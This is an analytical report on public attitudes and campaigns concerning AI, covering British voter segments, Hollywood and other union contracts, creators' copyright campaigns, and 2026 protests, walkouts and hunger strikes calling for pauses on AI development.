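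The clusters also may not exist. People's opinions usually shade into one another, and a clustering program can divide a continuous range of opinion into groups just as it can find real ones. Someone halfway between two clusters still gets only one label. Repeating the analysis on new people would test whether the same clusters appear, but Trippenbach and colleagues don't report having done so. Twenty clusters among 10,000 people also means about 500 people in each, or 100 per country if they are evenly spread, so the margin of error for a cluster within one country is again about ten points.

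Campaigners can still use the descriptions as suggestions about where to look for recruits. Worried office workers who use AI every day and people who already sign petitions are plausible candidates. The figure of 20.2 million for the first group is not reliable as an exact count.

### British voters

Diffusion divided British adults into six "mindsets" based on their views of AI, such as how worried or excited they were and who they expected to benefit from it.

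| Mindset | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI | Political activity in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% | Not given |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% | 57% signed a petition |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 82% | 53% signed a petition |
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 81% | 45% did nothing |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 83% | Not given |
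| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% | 53% did nothing |

About a quarter of the Alarmed Populists and Pragmatic Sceptics had also contacted their MP, although the petitions and letters could have been about any issue. These two groups make up over a third of adults and are the best prospects for a campaign. The Disengaged Traditionalists are as worried as the Pragmatic Sceptics, but Diffusion expects them to get involved only when AI tangibly affects their lives. If that is right, the Disengaged Traditionalists, the largest worried group in Britain, would respond sooner to a layoff or a new data centre than to a prediction of unemployment or extinction.

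Groups with similarly high rates of AI use can view it differently. About four in five Market Optimists and Pragmatic Sceptics have used AI, but the Sceptics are three times as likely to be concerned about it.

Demands for safety rules and for artists' consent both have wide support in Britain. Seventy-eight per cent wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10 per cent preferred to trust companies. On copyright, 70 per cent wanted AI companies to have to get creators' permission and pay them, while 17 per cent thought the companies needed access to copyrighted material to keep Britain competitive. Most of the public therefore already agrees with creative workers on copyright, though few people name the threat to culture as AI's main drawback.

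Diffusion argues that presenting AI regulation as a limit on billionaires' power is the best way to unite voters on the left and the populist right. When asked to choose, 90 per cent of Green voters, 62 per cent of Labour voters and 55 per cent of Reform UK voters preferred reining in billionaires to supporting business to drive growth. Conservatives were split, with 47 per cent for reining in billionaires and 49 per cent for supporting business. This fits Social Change Lab's finding that anger is associated with action. But the question was about billionaires and business in general, so it doesn't show that Reform voters would support a particular AI restriction if a campaign presented it as a limit on billionaires' power.

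There is less support for another of Diffusion's theories, that people who are anxious about AI move to the Greens if they still trust the state to act and to Reform if they don't. The regional figures fit this poorly. In the East Midlands, 64 per cent had no trust at all in the government to control AI, and support for Reform had risen by 11 points since the 2024 election. In Scotland, only 51 per cent had no trust at all, but support for Reform had risen by 21 points. Scotland would also account for only about 230 of the survey's 2,774 people, too few to support a detailed theory of why voters switch.

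### Members of Parliament

A message that ranks last with the public may still persuade legislators, because campaigners can meet them one at a time and answer their objections. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns on the risk of extinction, reported in December 2025 that more than 100 members of the House of Commons and House of Lords had backed its campaign. The statement they supported cites the experts who called the risk of extinction a global priority, warns that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

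Signing a public statement is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because looking foolish can hurt a politician. It shows that an extinction message doesn't necessarily put politicians off. But 100 members are only about 7 per cent of the two Houses, and ControlAI presumably began with those it thought most likely to listen. Nobody has briefed a similar group of members about jobs to see whether more of them would sign.

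The request was also easy to accept. Labour had promised binding rules for the leading AI developers in its 2024 manifesto, and most of the public wants them, so a member could sign without believing that extinction is likely. A statement calling for a halt to AI development would have been a harder test. The signatures showed that some legislators would support regulation, but Diffusion notes that the government had still not introduced an AI bill when its report came out in 2026.

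## Campaigns by creative workers and other unions

Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118, over AI and other grievances. Video game performers struck for almost eleven months from July 2024, when AI was the only issue their union and the companies had not settled. The strikers gave up wages, which no survey experiment on AI has required of its participants. They also belonged to unions decades older than ChatGPT, so the strikes show that fear of losing work can motivate people who are already organised.

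### What creative workers say they have lost

In January 2026 the Association of Photographers, a British trade body, surveyed its members about copyright and AI. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of respondents said they had lost work to generative AI and 96.1 per cent wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated work. According to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*, about 600 people replied, a fifth of the association's roughly 3,000 members.

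About 350 photographers reported losing work. The true share of members who lost work would be 12 per cent if none of those who didn't answer the survey had lost any, and 92 per cent if all of them had. The real figure is probably below 58 per cent, because photographers who have lost commissions have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. Respondents also had to guess why a client had stopped hiring them, since a photographer can't easily tell whether the client used AI, found someone cheaper or cut the budget.

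The share of photographers who had lost work to AI was also 58 per cent in 2025, but PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports that the average loss rose by 142 per cent in a year. The same kinds of photographer may each be losing more, but a few very large losses can also raise an average based on a few hundred replies.

The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) describes a survey that the Society of Authors, a British union, sent to its 12,500 members and other authors in January 2024. Among those who replied, 26 per cent of illustrators and 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to AI. Nearly two-thirds of fiction writers expected AI to reduce their future income.

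In January 2026 the society, the photographers' association, the actors' union Equity, the Independent Society of Musicians and the Association of Illustrators published a joint report, *Brave New World?*, which drew on surveys they had run between 2023 and 2025. MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026) highlights its claims that a third of illustrators had lost commissions and that 99 per cent of creative workers said companies had scraped their work without permission. The figure for illustrators is close to the earlier survey's. The 99 per cent figure measures what workers believe, because AI companies rarely publish lists of what they copied and few artists can check. The surveys also had different questions, years and memberships, so their results cannot be combined into a figure for creative workers in general.

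The five bodies leading the campaign want the law to require consent and fair payment, but 89.9 per cent of the photographers who replied were not interested in licensing their pictures for AI training. A consent rule would let them refuse, but if their clients used models trained on other people's photographs, they might get neither licensing fees nor work.

None of this shows who has taken action. A photographer whose commissions have halved since last year may have joined a lawsuit, retrained or given up.

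### The strikes of 2023

Before its strike, the Writers Guild of America asked the studios to promise not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts, not to treat AI-generated text as source material, and not to train AI on scripts written by guild members. Treating AI-generated text as source material could have reduced a writer's credit and pay. The studios rejected all three requests and offered an annual meeting about technology.

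The 2023 writers' strike grew out of a dispute about money, and AI was a late addition. Streaming had shortened television seasons and reduced residuals, the payments that writers and actors receive when a company shows their work again. Studios were also hiring fewer writers for each series, and for less time. Writers would probably have struck even without ChatGPT. But the demand about AI, which had looked like a side issue in the spring, was on many picket signs by summer, and journalists around the world reported the strike as a fight against machines.

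The guild won the first two promises. Under the 2023 contract, a studio also can't require a writer to use AI, and must tell the writer if any material it hands over came from AI. The guild did not win the ban on training, only the right to argue later that such training was illegal or broke the agreement.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, focused on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a real performer's face or voice. Its negotiator said the studios had proposed to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans forever. The studios denied this, but accusations like it make people angry because they involve a specific wrongdoer and a specific sum. The final contract required consent and payment for replicas. It also included over $1 billion in new pay and benefit funding, according to SAG-AFTRA, so we can't tell how many members walked out over AI. Seventy-eight per cent of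 those who voted approved the contract, and some who opposed it thought the AI terms were too weak.

Hollywood's directors obtained a similar promise without striking. Their agreement, reached in June 2023, said that AI could not take over members' duties. The writers were already on strike by then, and the studios badly needed a deal with at least one union.

The video game strike is the clearest evidence that a dispute over AI alone can keep people on strike. SAG-AFTRA said the two sides had agreed on 24 of 25 proposals when the strike began. The performers eventually won consent and disclosure rules for replicas, and the right to suspend their consent during a strike. The strike was easier on them than the one in film and television, though, because they could keep working for companies that signed interim agreements accepting the union's AI terms.

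### What the 2026 contracts settled

None of the three Hollywood guilds went on strike when their contracts came up for renewal in 2026, although AI had improved greatly by then. All three gave a lot of attention to health insurance. The writers' health fund was running short because jobs were fewer and medical costs were rising. The fund was a key focus of the writers' talks, according to the WGA's summary of the new contract, and they obtained at least $321 million in extra contributions over four years.

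The writers kept their 2023 protections on AI and gained one more. A company must now notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial system that generates new material. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but it has no veto and no fee is guaranteed. These terms are much weaker than the ban on training that the guild sought in 2023. The list of gains in WGA (2026), the announcement of the members' vote, does not include AI.

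The actors were expected to ask for more, in the form of a "Tilly Tax" named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Any production that used a synthetic performer (one that isn't a copy of a particular person) would have paid what a union actor would have earned into a fund, which would have removed the saving from not hiring an actor. Two studio sources quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* called the idea a nonstarter, because the studios regarded synthetic performers as still hypothetical.

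The union instead accepted a procedure for using synthetic performers. A producer may give a synthetic performer a role that a union member could play, but only if this brings "significant additional value". The producer has to notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic performer would be better than a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. If they can't agree, the union may ask an arbitrator to award damages, which can exceed the wage the producer saved.

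The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty helps actors. He expects each case to take about a month, which would seriously inconvenience a producer who has booked a soundstage. His argument is plausible for an expensive film, but the delay will deter producers less if synthetic performers become so cheap that waiting a month costs less than hiring a cast.

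TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that studios also can't use an actor's replica to replace that actor during a strike, and that they need an "articulable business reason" to scan anyone. The union had already come closer to the Tilly Tax in its 2025 commercials contract, which, according to SAG-AFTRA, removed the economic advantages of synthetic performers and required consent before anyone trained AI on a performer's data. The directors won a training programme that employers pay for and control over AI-generated footage, as DGA (2026) reports.

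Fewer members voted this time. Screen Daily counts 4,738 votes on the writers' contract, 90 per cent of them in favour, compared with about 9,000 votes after the 2023 strike. Among the actors, turnout fell from 38 to 19 per cent, and TheWrap reports that over 91 per cent of those who voted approved the contract. Members may have been satisfied, or they may have felt they had no choice. A shrinking industry makes people more afraid of losing work and less able to strike, because they have smaller savings and the studios need them less. The calm of 2026 is therefore poor evidence that Hollywood's workers had stopped worrying about AI.

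All three agreements last four years instead of the usual three. American unions normally promise not to strike while a contract is in force, so the writers probably cannot strike over AI before May 2030.

In December 2025 the British actors' union Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win better terms on AI. Over 99 per cent of those who voted said yes, on a turnout of 75 per cent. The ballot was indicative, which means it tested members' willingness to act but didn't authorise industrial action.

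### The copyright campaigns

Freelance illustrators, novelists and photographers can't easily strike, and American competition law makes it risky for them to agree on prices or terms together, which unionized employees can do. But they have copyright, which lets a single author sue a company without a ballot or a strike fund.

The British campaign began in opposition to a government proposal, made in December 2024, to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios, whose track titles together form a demand that the government not legalise music theft. In May 2025 over 400 well-known figures, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, signed a letter supporting Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords. Kidron wanted a data bill to require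 AI companies to disclose whose work they had used.

The Lords repeatedly voted for versions of this proposal, and the Commons repeatedly removed them. The bill became law in June 2025 with only a duty on the government to report on copyright and AI. Campaigners failed to get a disclosure rule despite famous supporters, months of sympathetic coverage and the backing of the Lords. They had more success in blocking the copyright exception that AI companies wanted, which the bill did not create.

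British creators campaigned again in January 2026 with the report *Brave New World?*, which they launched at Granary Square in King's Cross, London's technology district, according to Creative Boom. The photographers' association called generative AI "the greatest act of theft in modern history". The report came about a week after American artists and the Human Artistry Campaign had accused AI companies of stealing their work, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*. Both campaigns complained of theft, but the British one linked the complaint much more openly to jobs.

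American authors have had their biggest success in court. Several writers sued Anthropic for copying their books, and in June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. In the same week as the June ruling, another judge decided for Meta against 13 authors because they had not shown that its model damaged the market for their books, but suggested that other authors might be able to show this.

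The Anthropic settlement is probably the largest sum that creative workers have won from an AI company, but it has very little to do with losing work. Anthropic paid authors because of where it got its copies of their books. The amount per book did not depend on whether the author's sales had fallen, and the model stayed on the market. Copyright gave writers a way to act that office workers lack, but to use it they had to turn their fear of being replaced into a claim about copying, which a court could hear.

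Laws on the use of people's likenesses have been easier to pass than laws on AI training. A 2024 California law, which SAG-AFTRA supported, voids vague contract terms that would let a company replace a performer with a digital replica, unless the performer had a lawyer or a union. It imposes no requirements on companies that build AI models.

### Dockworkers, drivers and nurses

Dockworkers have won stronger protection than anyone in Hollywood, without relying on copyright or famous members. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days over pay and automation. The union settled pay first, with a 62 per cent rise over six years, and automation the following January. The contract rules out fully automated equipment and requires ports that bring in certain semi-automated cranes to hire workers alongside them.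 The dispute was mostly about cranes and vehicles rather than AI that writes scripts, but it shows how much the ability to stop work matters. A port strike quickly keeps fresh food from reaching shops, whereas a studio can rely on its back catalogue for months.

In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills backed by the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, that would have required a trained human in heavy driverless trucks. The governor vetoed both. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, wants the federal government to require a safety driver in robotaxis. Such a requirement would directly protect driving jobs, even after the technology had made them unnecessary.

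Nurses have been the most willing to protest in the street. In August 2026 hundreds of them stopped traffic in eight American cities to demand that hospitals drop the technology company Palantir, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* (2026). Nurses can speak for their patients as well as themselves, which may help if people are more willing to act on harms to others, as Social Change Lab found.

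*National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026) reports that Montefiore Medical Center in New York laid off 12 experienced nurses and replaced them with AI software, months after a strike had won contract protections against automation. Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse on the union's executive committee, called this a breach of the contract. If an arbitrator agrees, the nurses may get their jobs back. If not, the clause was weaker than its negotiators thought. The day of action that followed also called for a single-payer health system, so its turnout would not have measured opposition to AI alone.

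Other unions have sought AI protections through contract bargaining. Phillips's *AI, meet CBA* describes how Kristine Sherred, a reporter at the Tacoma News Tribune, found a colleague's article republished in flat prose without his name after their employer, McClatchy, put it through an AI rewriting tool. Sherred's union, the NewsGuild, made AI central to its contract campaign. Public sector unions in Ontario have also asked for AI clauses, but Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes an arbitration ruling that showed employers resisting them.

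The Economic Policy Institute wrote its November 2026 brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, with the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The brief argues that Congress should make it easier to form unions because they have already won limits on surveillance and displacement. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. The California laws of September 2026 reach further than any contract, but the strictest of them, which require human teachers and professors, cover public employees whose unions were already strong.

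### Unions that gain from AI

Mills Rodrigo (2026) writes in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that some unions have begun organizing, but the labour movement as a whole is not leading the opposition to AI. The main reason is data-centre construction. Spending on building data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all the growth in non-residential construction that month. Without data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June would have been nearly 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. A local branch of the electricians' union in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of apprentices.

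Construction unions, by contrast, have lobbied hard against state and national moratoriums on data centres, and in March 2026 their 14-union coalition announced a training partnership with OpenAI. Construction workers have little of the uncertainty that discourages office workers from campaigning, because an electrician on a data centre site knows exactly which job a moratorium would end.

Unions have since disagreed publicly over data centres. In August, an official of the Virginia electricians' branch urged the public in the *New York Times* to support them. The president of the office workers' union replied in the *Guardian* that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. Both were defending their members' jobs. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, names unions of nurses, university professors and flight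 attendants among the supporters of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill to pause data centre construction.

Critics of AI often want a share of the profits from it. When union leaders joined Sanders in April to attack "AI oligarchs", Shawn Fain, president of the car workers' union, asked for a fair share of the profits. He has also been pressing for a 32-hour week. A union that expects AI to fund shorter hours has a reason not to try to stop AI.

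### Why creative workers could act

Existing unions explain most of the difference between the groups that have won contract terms and those that have only published reports. Screenwriters, actors, dockworkers and nurses had members, money and a contract that was about to expire. British illustrators and photographers share the screenwriters' grievance and, by their own account, have lost more work, but they had no employer that needed to reach an agreement with them.

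Copyright partly makes up for the lack of a union. Book authors could sue Anthropic because they held copyright in their books. Screenwriters usually can't sue on those grounds because studios own their scripts, so they have to bargain for a say in how studios license them. Workers with neither a union nor a copyright, such as the laid-off office staff who make up much of the count of AI job losses, have not mounted a strike or lawsuit of comparable size.

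A campaign seems to need an identifiable opponent, but having one is not enough. Every group described here could name one, whether a studio, a port operator, a hospital or an AI company, but an office worker whose employer publicly attributes a layoff to AI can name one too.

Public sympathy probably mattered less than artists tend to think. In a Gallup poll in August 2023, 72 per cent of Americans sided with the writers against the studios, but 75 per cent sided with car workers against the car companies. Americans were generally on the side of workers that summer. Creative workers also have fame, which helps them get attention. A silent album gets reviewed, and the directors' union has Christopher Nolan to announce its contract, whereas 12 nurses in the Bronx make only local news. But the defeat of Kidron's proposal suggests that attention alone doesn't change the law.

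These comparisons start mostly from groups that acted, and any list of strikes will make unions look decisive. A better study would take every occupation that AI threatens and check which ones organised. Until someone does that, the building trades are a reason for caution, because they used their strong unions to speed up AI.

### Licences, bargaining terms and pauses

Of the three Hollywood guilds and five British bodies described above, only SAG-AFTRA is known to have backed a halt to any kind of AI development. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement that repeats the 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. The declaration's list of supporters in May did not include the writers' or directors' guilds. The other seven have asked for consent, payment, labels or limits on how employers use AI.

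| Organisation | What it seeks for its members | Known support for a pause or ban |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Consent, pay and bargaining over replicas and synthetic performers | Endorsed a ban on superintelligence |
| Writers' and directors' guilds | Human authorship, control and notice of licensing | None |
| Five British creators' bodies | Consent and payment for training | None |
| American Federation of Teachers | Training and safety standards for schools | Endorsed the same ban; its president wants a pause |
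| National Nurses United | Hospitals to drop Palantir | Data centre moratorium; partner in the walkout for a freeze |
| Professors' and flight attendants' unions | Not covered here | Data centre moratorium |
| Teamsters | Safety drivers in robotaxis | None |
| Building trades | Union labour on data centres | None; construction unions oppose moratoriums |

At least five unions have therefore supported some kind of pause or ban, and only one of them represents creative workers. The number could be higher, because a union can back a bill without appearing on any of these lists.

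Fewer unions have spoken about extinction. The declaration calls for humans to stay in control and for AI to be unable to resist shutdown, but it doesn't mention human extinction. It opens with a "race to replace" people as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs, which helps to explain why an actors' union could sign it. National Nurses United is the only union among the partners that Irreplaceable lists for its October walkout. The walkout's organisers did say that AI could kill everyone, but the union's partnership doesn't necessarily mean it agrees.

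On 1 December 2026, Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks" and a ban on AI that improves itself (Weingarten 2026, *We Must Keep Humans in Control*). The main reason was the loss of human control, though Weingarten also cited workers' economic security. Weingarten made the call in the first person and mentioned no vote by members, so it doesn't show that teachers in general fear extinction. In the same text, Weingarten also described the AI industry's debts as an "existential threat" to members' pensions.

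Weingarten's union still works with AI companies, and runs an academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic that trains teachers to use AI. Mills Rodrigo reports that over the summer Weingarten declined to support a national moratorium on data centres. These positions are compatible if the aim is to keep today's tools and stop more dangerous ones. A construction union would find that aim much easier to accept than a freeze on building data centres.

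Unions' silence about a pause is also weaker evidence of their views than it seems, because unions bargain with employers. Netflix can agree not to scan an actor, but it has no say over whether OpenAI stops training models. SAG-AFTRA endorsed the ban on superintelligence the same spring it was negotiating over the words "significant additional value".

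## Street protests, petitions and ballots over AI

Anyone can join a street protest, while a strike requires a union and a copyright suit requires a copyright. Protests are therefore a good place to look for laid-off office workers, freelance illustrators and people who fear human extinction, but few of them have come so far. Britain's biggest AI protest drew about 300 people at its peak, and a national walkout in the United States in October 2026 drew about two dozen outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. Two weeks later, far more Americans voted on data centres and rejected them almost everywhere, though their stated reasons concerned water and electricity bills more than what AI systems do.

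### The London march of February 2026

Two groups organised the march. PauseAI wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding international treaty, to prevent a catastrophe. Da Rui and Fournes report in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group has spent about $600,000 since 2023, is organised in more than 15 countries and has thousands of supporters and volunteers. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive, and the figures come from an appeal for donations.

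Pull the Plug began at the end of 2025. According to Transformer, its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor. The group wants citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and deliberate, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops.

Transformer reports an estimate of 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Both figures are tiny for London, but a PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people. More people may have come because more were asked. Pull the Plug had its own contacts, and so did Global Action Plan, which supported the march and coordinated demonstrations against data centres around Britain that weekend. The growth therefore doesn't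 prove that more people had become afraid of AI.

The march passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, stopping for speeches. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk. Irina Tavera, its organising director, warned about autonomous weapons and argued that countries could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" to each.

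The marchers' own reasons were just as varied. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came together, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". She said AI was scraping their work and replacing them. Her friend feared a time when people wouldn't need to make art. A musician suggested licensing AI for legitimate uses only. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but worried about being turned into a paperclip, a reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that destroys humanity while pursuing a trivial goal. Many marchers also mentioned data centres and their water use.

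Few of the marchers seem to have followed AI policy regularly. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon dominated that week's headlines, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked about it hadn't been following the story.

Afterwards the marchers discussed their fears in small groups. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people there "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". If so, people worried about illustration or water would have come to support PauseAI's main demand within an afternoon. An attendee disagreed in a comment on the article. By this account, people sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, someone at each table summarised them, and nobody appeared to change their mind. Existential risk was on several lists because people who already believed in it had raised it, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

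The same attendee complained that a PauseAI representative had given a speech without mentioning existential risk. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did talk about it. Both accounts may be accurate, because several people spoke for the group. Marching alongside people who fear extinction doesn't seem to have persuaded many other protesters to share that fear.

### The October walkout

Irreplaceable, which organised the American walkout, launched in August 2026. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions founded it to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation.

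The Irreplaceable campaign's partners came mostly from existing progressive causes. It eventually listed 22 partners, including National Nurses United, Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, Voters of Tomorrow, and climate and environmental groups such as the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch. Stop the AI Race, which campaigns for AI companies to pause together, was one of the few groups devoted to AI. The list included no artists' guild or illustrators' association, although stolen work was the first of the present harms the campaign named.

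Irreplaceable's call to walk out put extinction first. It opened with quotations from people in the industry, including Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance came later, the reverse of the order Engagious recommended. In Engagious's focus groups, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals more than conservatives, so this opening may have suited Irreplaceable's partners better than the country as a whole.

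Irreplaceable also invoked the million-strong nuclear freeze march of 1982, but its own turnout was much smaller. KQED reports rallies across 50 cities and college campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens at the State University of New York at Purchase. If sites averaged 20 to 60 people, the national total would be 1,000 to 3,000. However, two sites are a poor basis for an average, and a large rally elsewhere could raise the total considerably.

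The students who spoke to reporters didn't emphasise extinction the way the campaign had. Ryan Dolinsky, a final-year student of mathematics, computer science and social sciences at Purchase, worried about AI taking coding and other entry-level jobs. Another final-year student complained that people could no longer write basic essays without AI. A first-year student at Fordham University called AI dangerous and unregulated, terms that could refer to almost any harm. In Boston, organisers expected speakers to cover jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). In San Francisco, one placard read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and another "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

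The students' answers fit Seismic's finding that most students worry about finding work in a world with AI. They are weaker evidence that fear for jobs can lead workers to protest, because an employee who walks out may lose a day's pay or annoy the manager who decides on layoffs, while a student misses a lecture. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) also concerned students, and none of these reports describes a group of employees walking out.

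### Marches, arrests and a hunger strike in San Francisco

Protesters in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, have often made narrower demands. On 11 July 2026, Stop the AI Race marched between the two companies' offices. It asked the head of every major AI company to promise to pause frontier development if every other major company credibly did the same. The novelist Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, praised the precision of this demand and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Adding more reasons to protest can therefore put some people off, though a single account doesn't show how many.

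The campaign's next rally suggests that dramatic news isn't enough to draw a large crowd. In mid-September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly warned about the dangers of AI's progress, and Amodei called for companies to slow it down. Days later, on 17 September, about two dozen people came to a rally outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

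Another San Francisco march, on 14 November, combined demands to halt AI progress and to stop replacing workers. Marchers might have come for either demand or both, so even an exact headcount wouldn't show which had more appeal.

Five days later, more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, describes them as reminding the public that the company had invoked the end of the world while becoming rich. After most of the crowd had left, police arrested four people for blocking the front doors, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI.

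| Protest in 2026 | Reported attendance |
|---|---|
| London march, late February | About 300 at the peak |
| Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco, 17 September | About two dozen |
| Walkout to freeze AI, San Francisco, 20 October | About two dozen |
| Walkout to freeze AI, SUNY Purchase, 20 October | Dozens |
| Protest at Anthropic, San Francisco, 19 November | More than 100 |

The protest at Anthropic was at least four times the size of the October walkout in the same city, but that doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe attract more people than a broad list of harms. A stock market listing gave protesters a specific company and day to protest, while the walkout's supporters were spread across 50 places. The September rally also drew only two dozen people, despite its narrow focus on the AI race.

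On 23 November Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. Callender's main demand was that the company stop work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists other demands, including that Anthropic stop developing AI altogether and put at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Several people joined Callender in skipping Thanksgiving dinner. On 2 December, the strike's tenth day, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency about the danger and their willingness to take drastic measures.

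Part of that gap is deliberate, since PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The article also reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, said attendance was low because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". A small, brief PauseAI protest led Michael Trazzi to think that a company would respond only to people who kept coming back and annoying it, so he spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind.

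Outside the unions, the people known to have made large sacrifices over AI have mostly talked about extinction or loss of control. Besides the hunger strikers, they include Laiba Rehman, the student who put a degree on hold for PauseAI. Rehman told Huck about crying several times a week over the danger, and helped organise an emergency protest when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning. A message that most people reject can evidently still produce a few very committed activists, which rankings of messages might miss. But these examples can't show that fear of extinction is more likely than fear of unemployment to make someone act.

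Poor job prospects can make it easier for people to act on their fear of existential risk. A software developer who commented on da Rui and Fournes' article joined PauseAI early in 2026 out of concern about existential risk, then quit work to volunteer full time. The alternative was to find a high-paying job and donate money, but the developer thought this unlikely now that AI was "basically replacing software devs".

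### What signatures measure

Petitions attract far more people than marches, partly because signing takes a minute. More than 50,000 people signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, while PauseAI's largest march had 300 participants. The difference is not a reliable measure of signatories' willingness to march, because people anywhere in the world could sign and most of them had no march nearby.

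The number of signatures also depends heavily on who is collecting them. In a comment to da Rui and Fournes, a member of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, observed that the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement had won much more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and wondered whether people disliked being associated with PauseAI. Someone replying for PauseAI blamed the group's limited reach. The institute spent $17 million in 2024, about 85 times PauseAI's average annual spending, and some famous scientists keep their distance from PauseAI to look moderate. Comparing a jobs petition with an extinction petition would therefore mean little unless the same organisation promoted both to similar people.

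### Data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states decided local measures on data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against the industry in almost all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), which lists utility bills, water use and air pollution as opponents' main complaints.

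The opposition crosses party lines. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes nearly 200 Republican and Democratic activists who met in Virginia to discuss the environmental and social effects of data centres, which they blamed on corporate greed. The meeting was only about data centres in one state, but it drew two-thirds as many people as the London march did at its peak.

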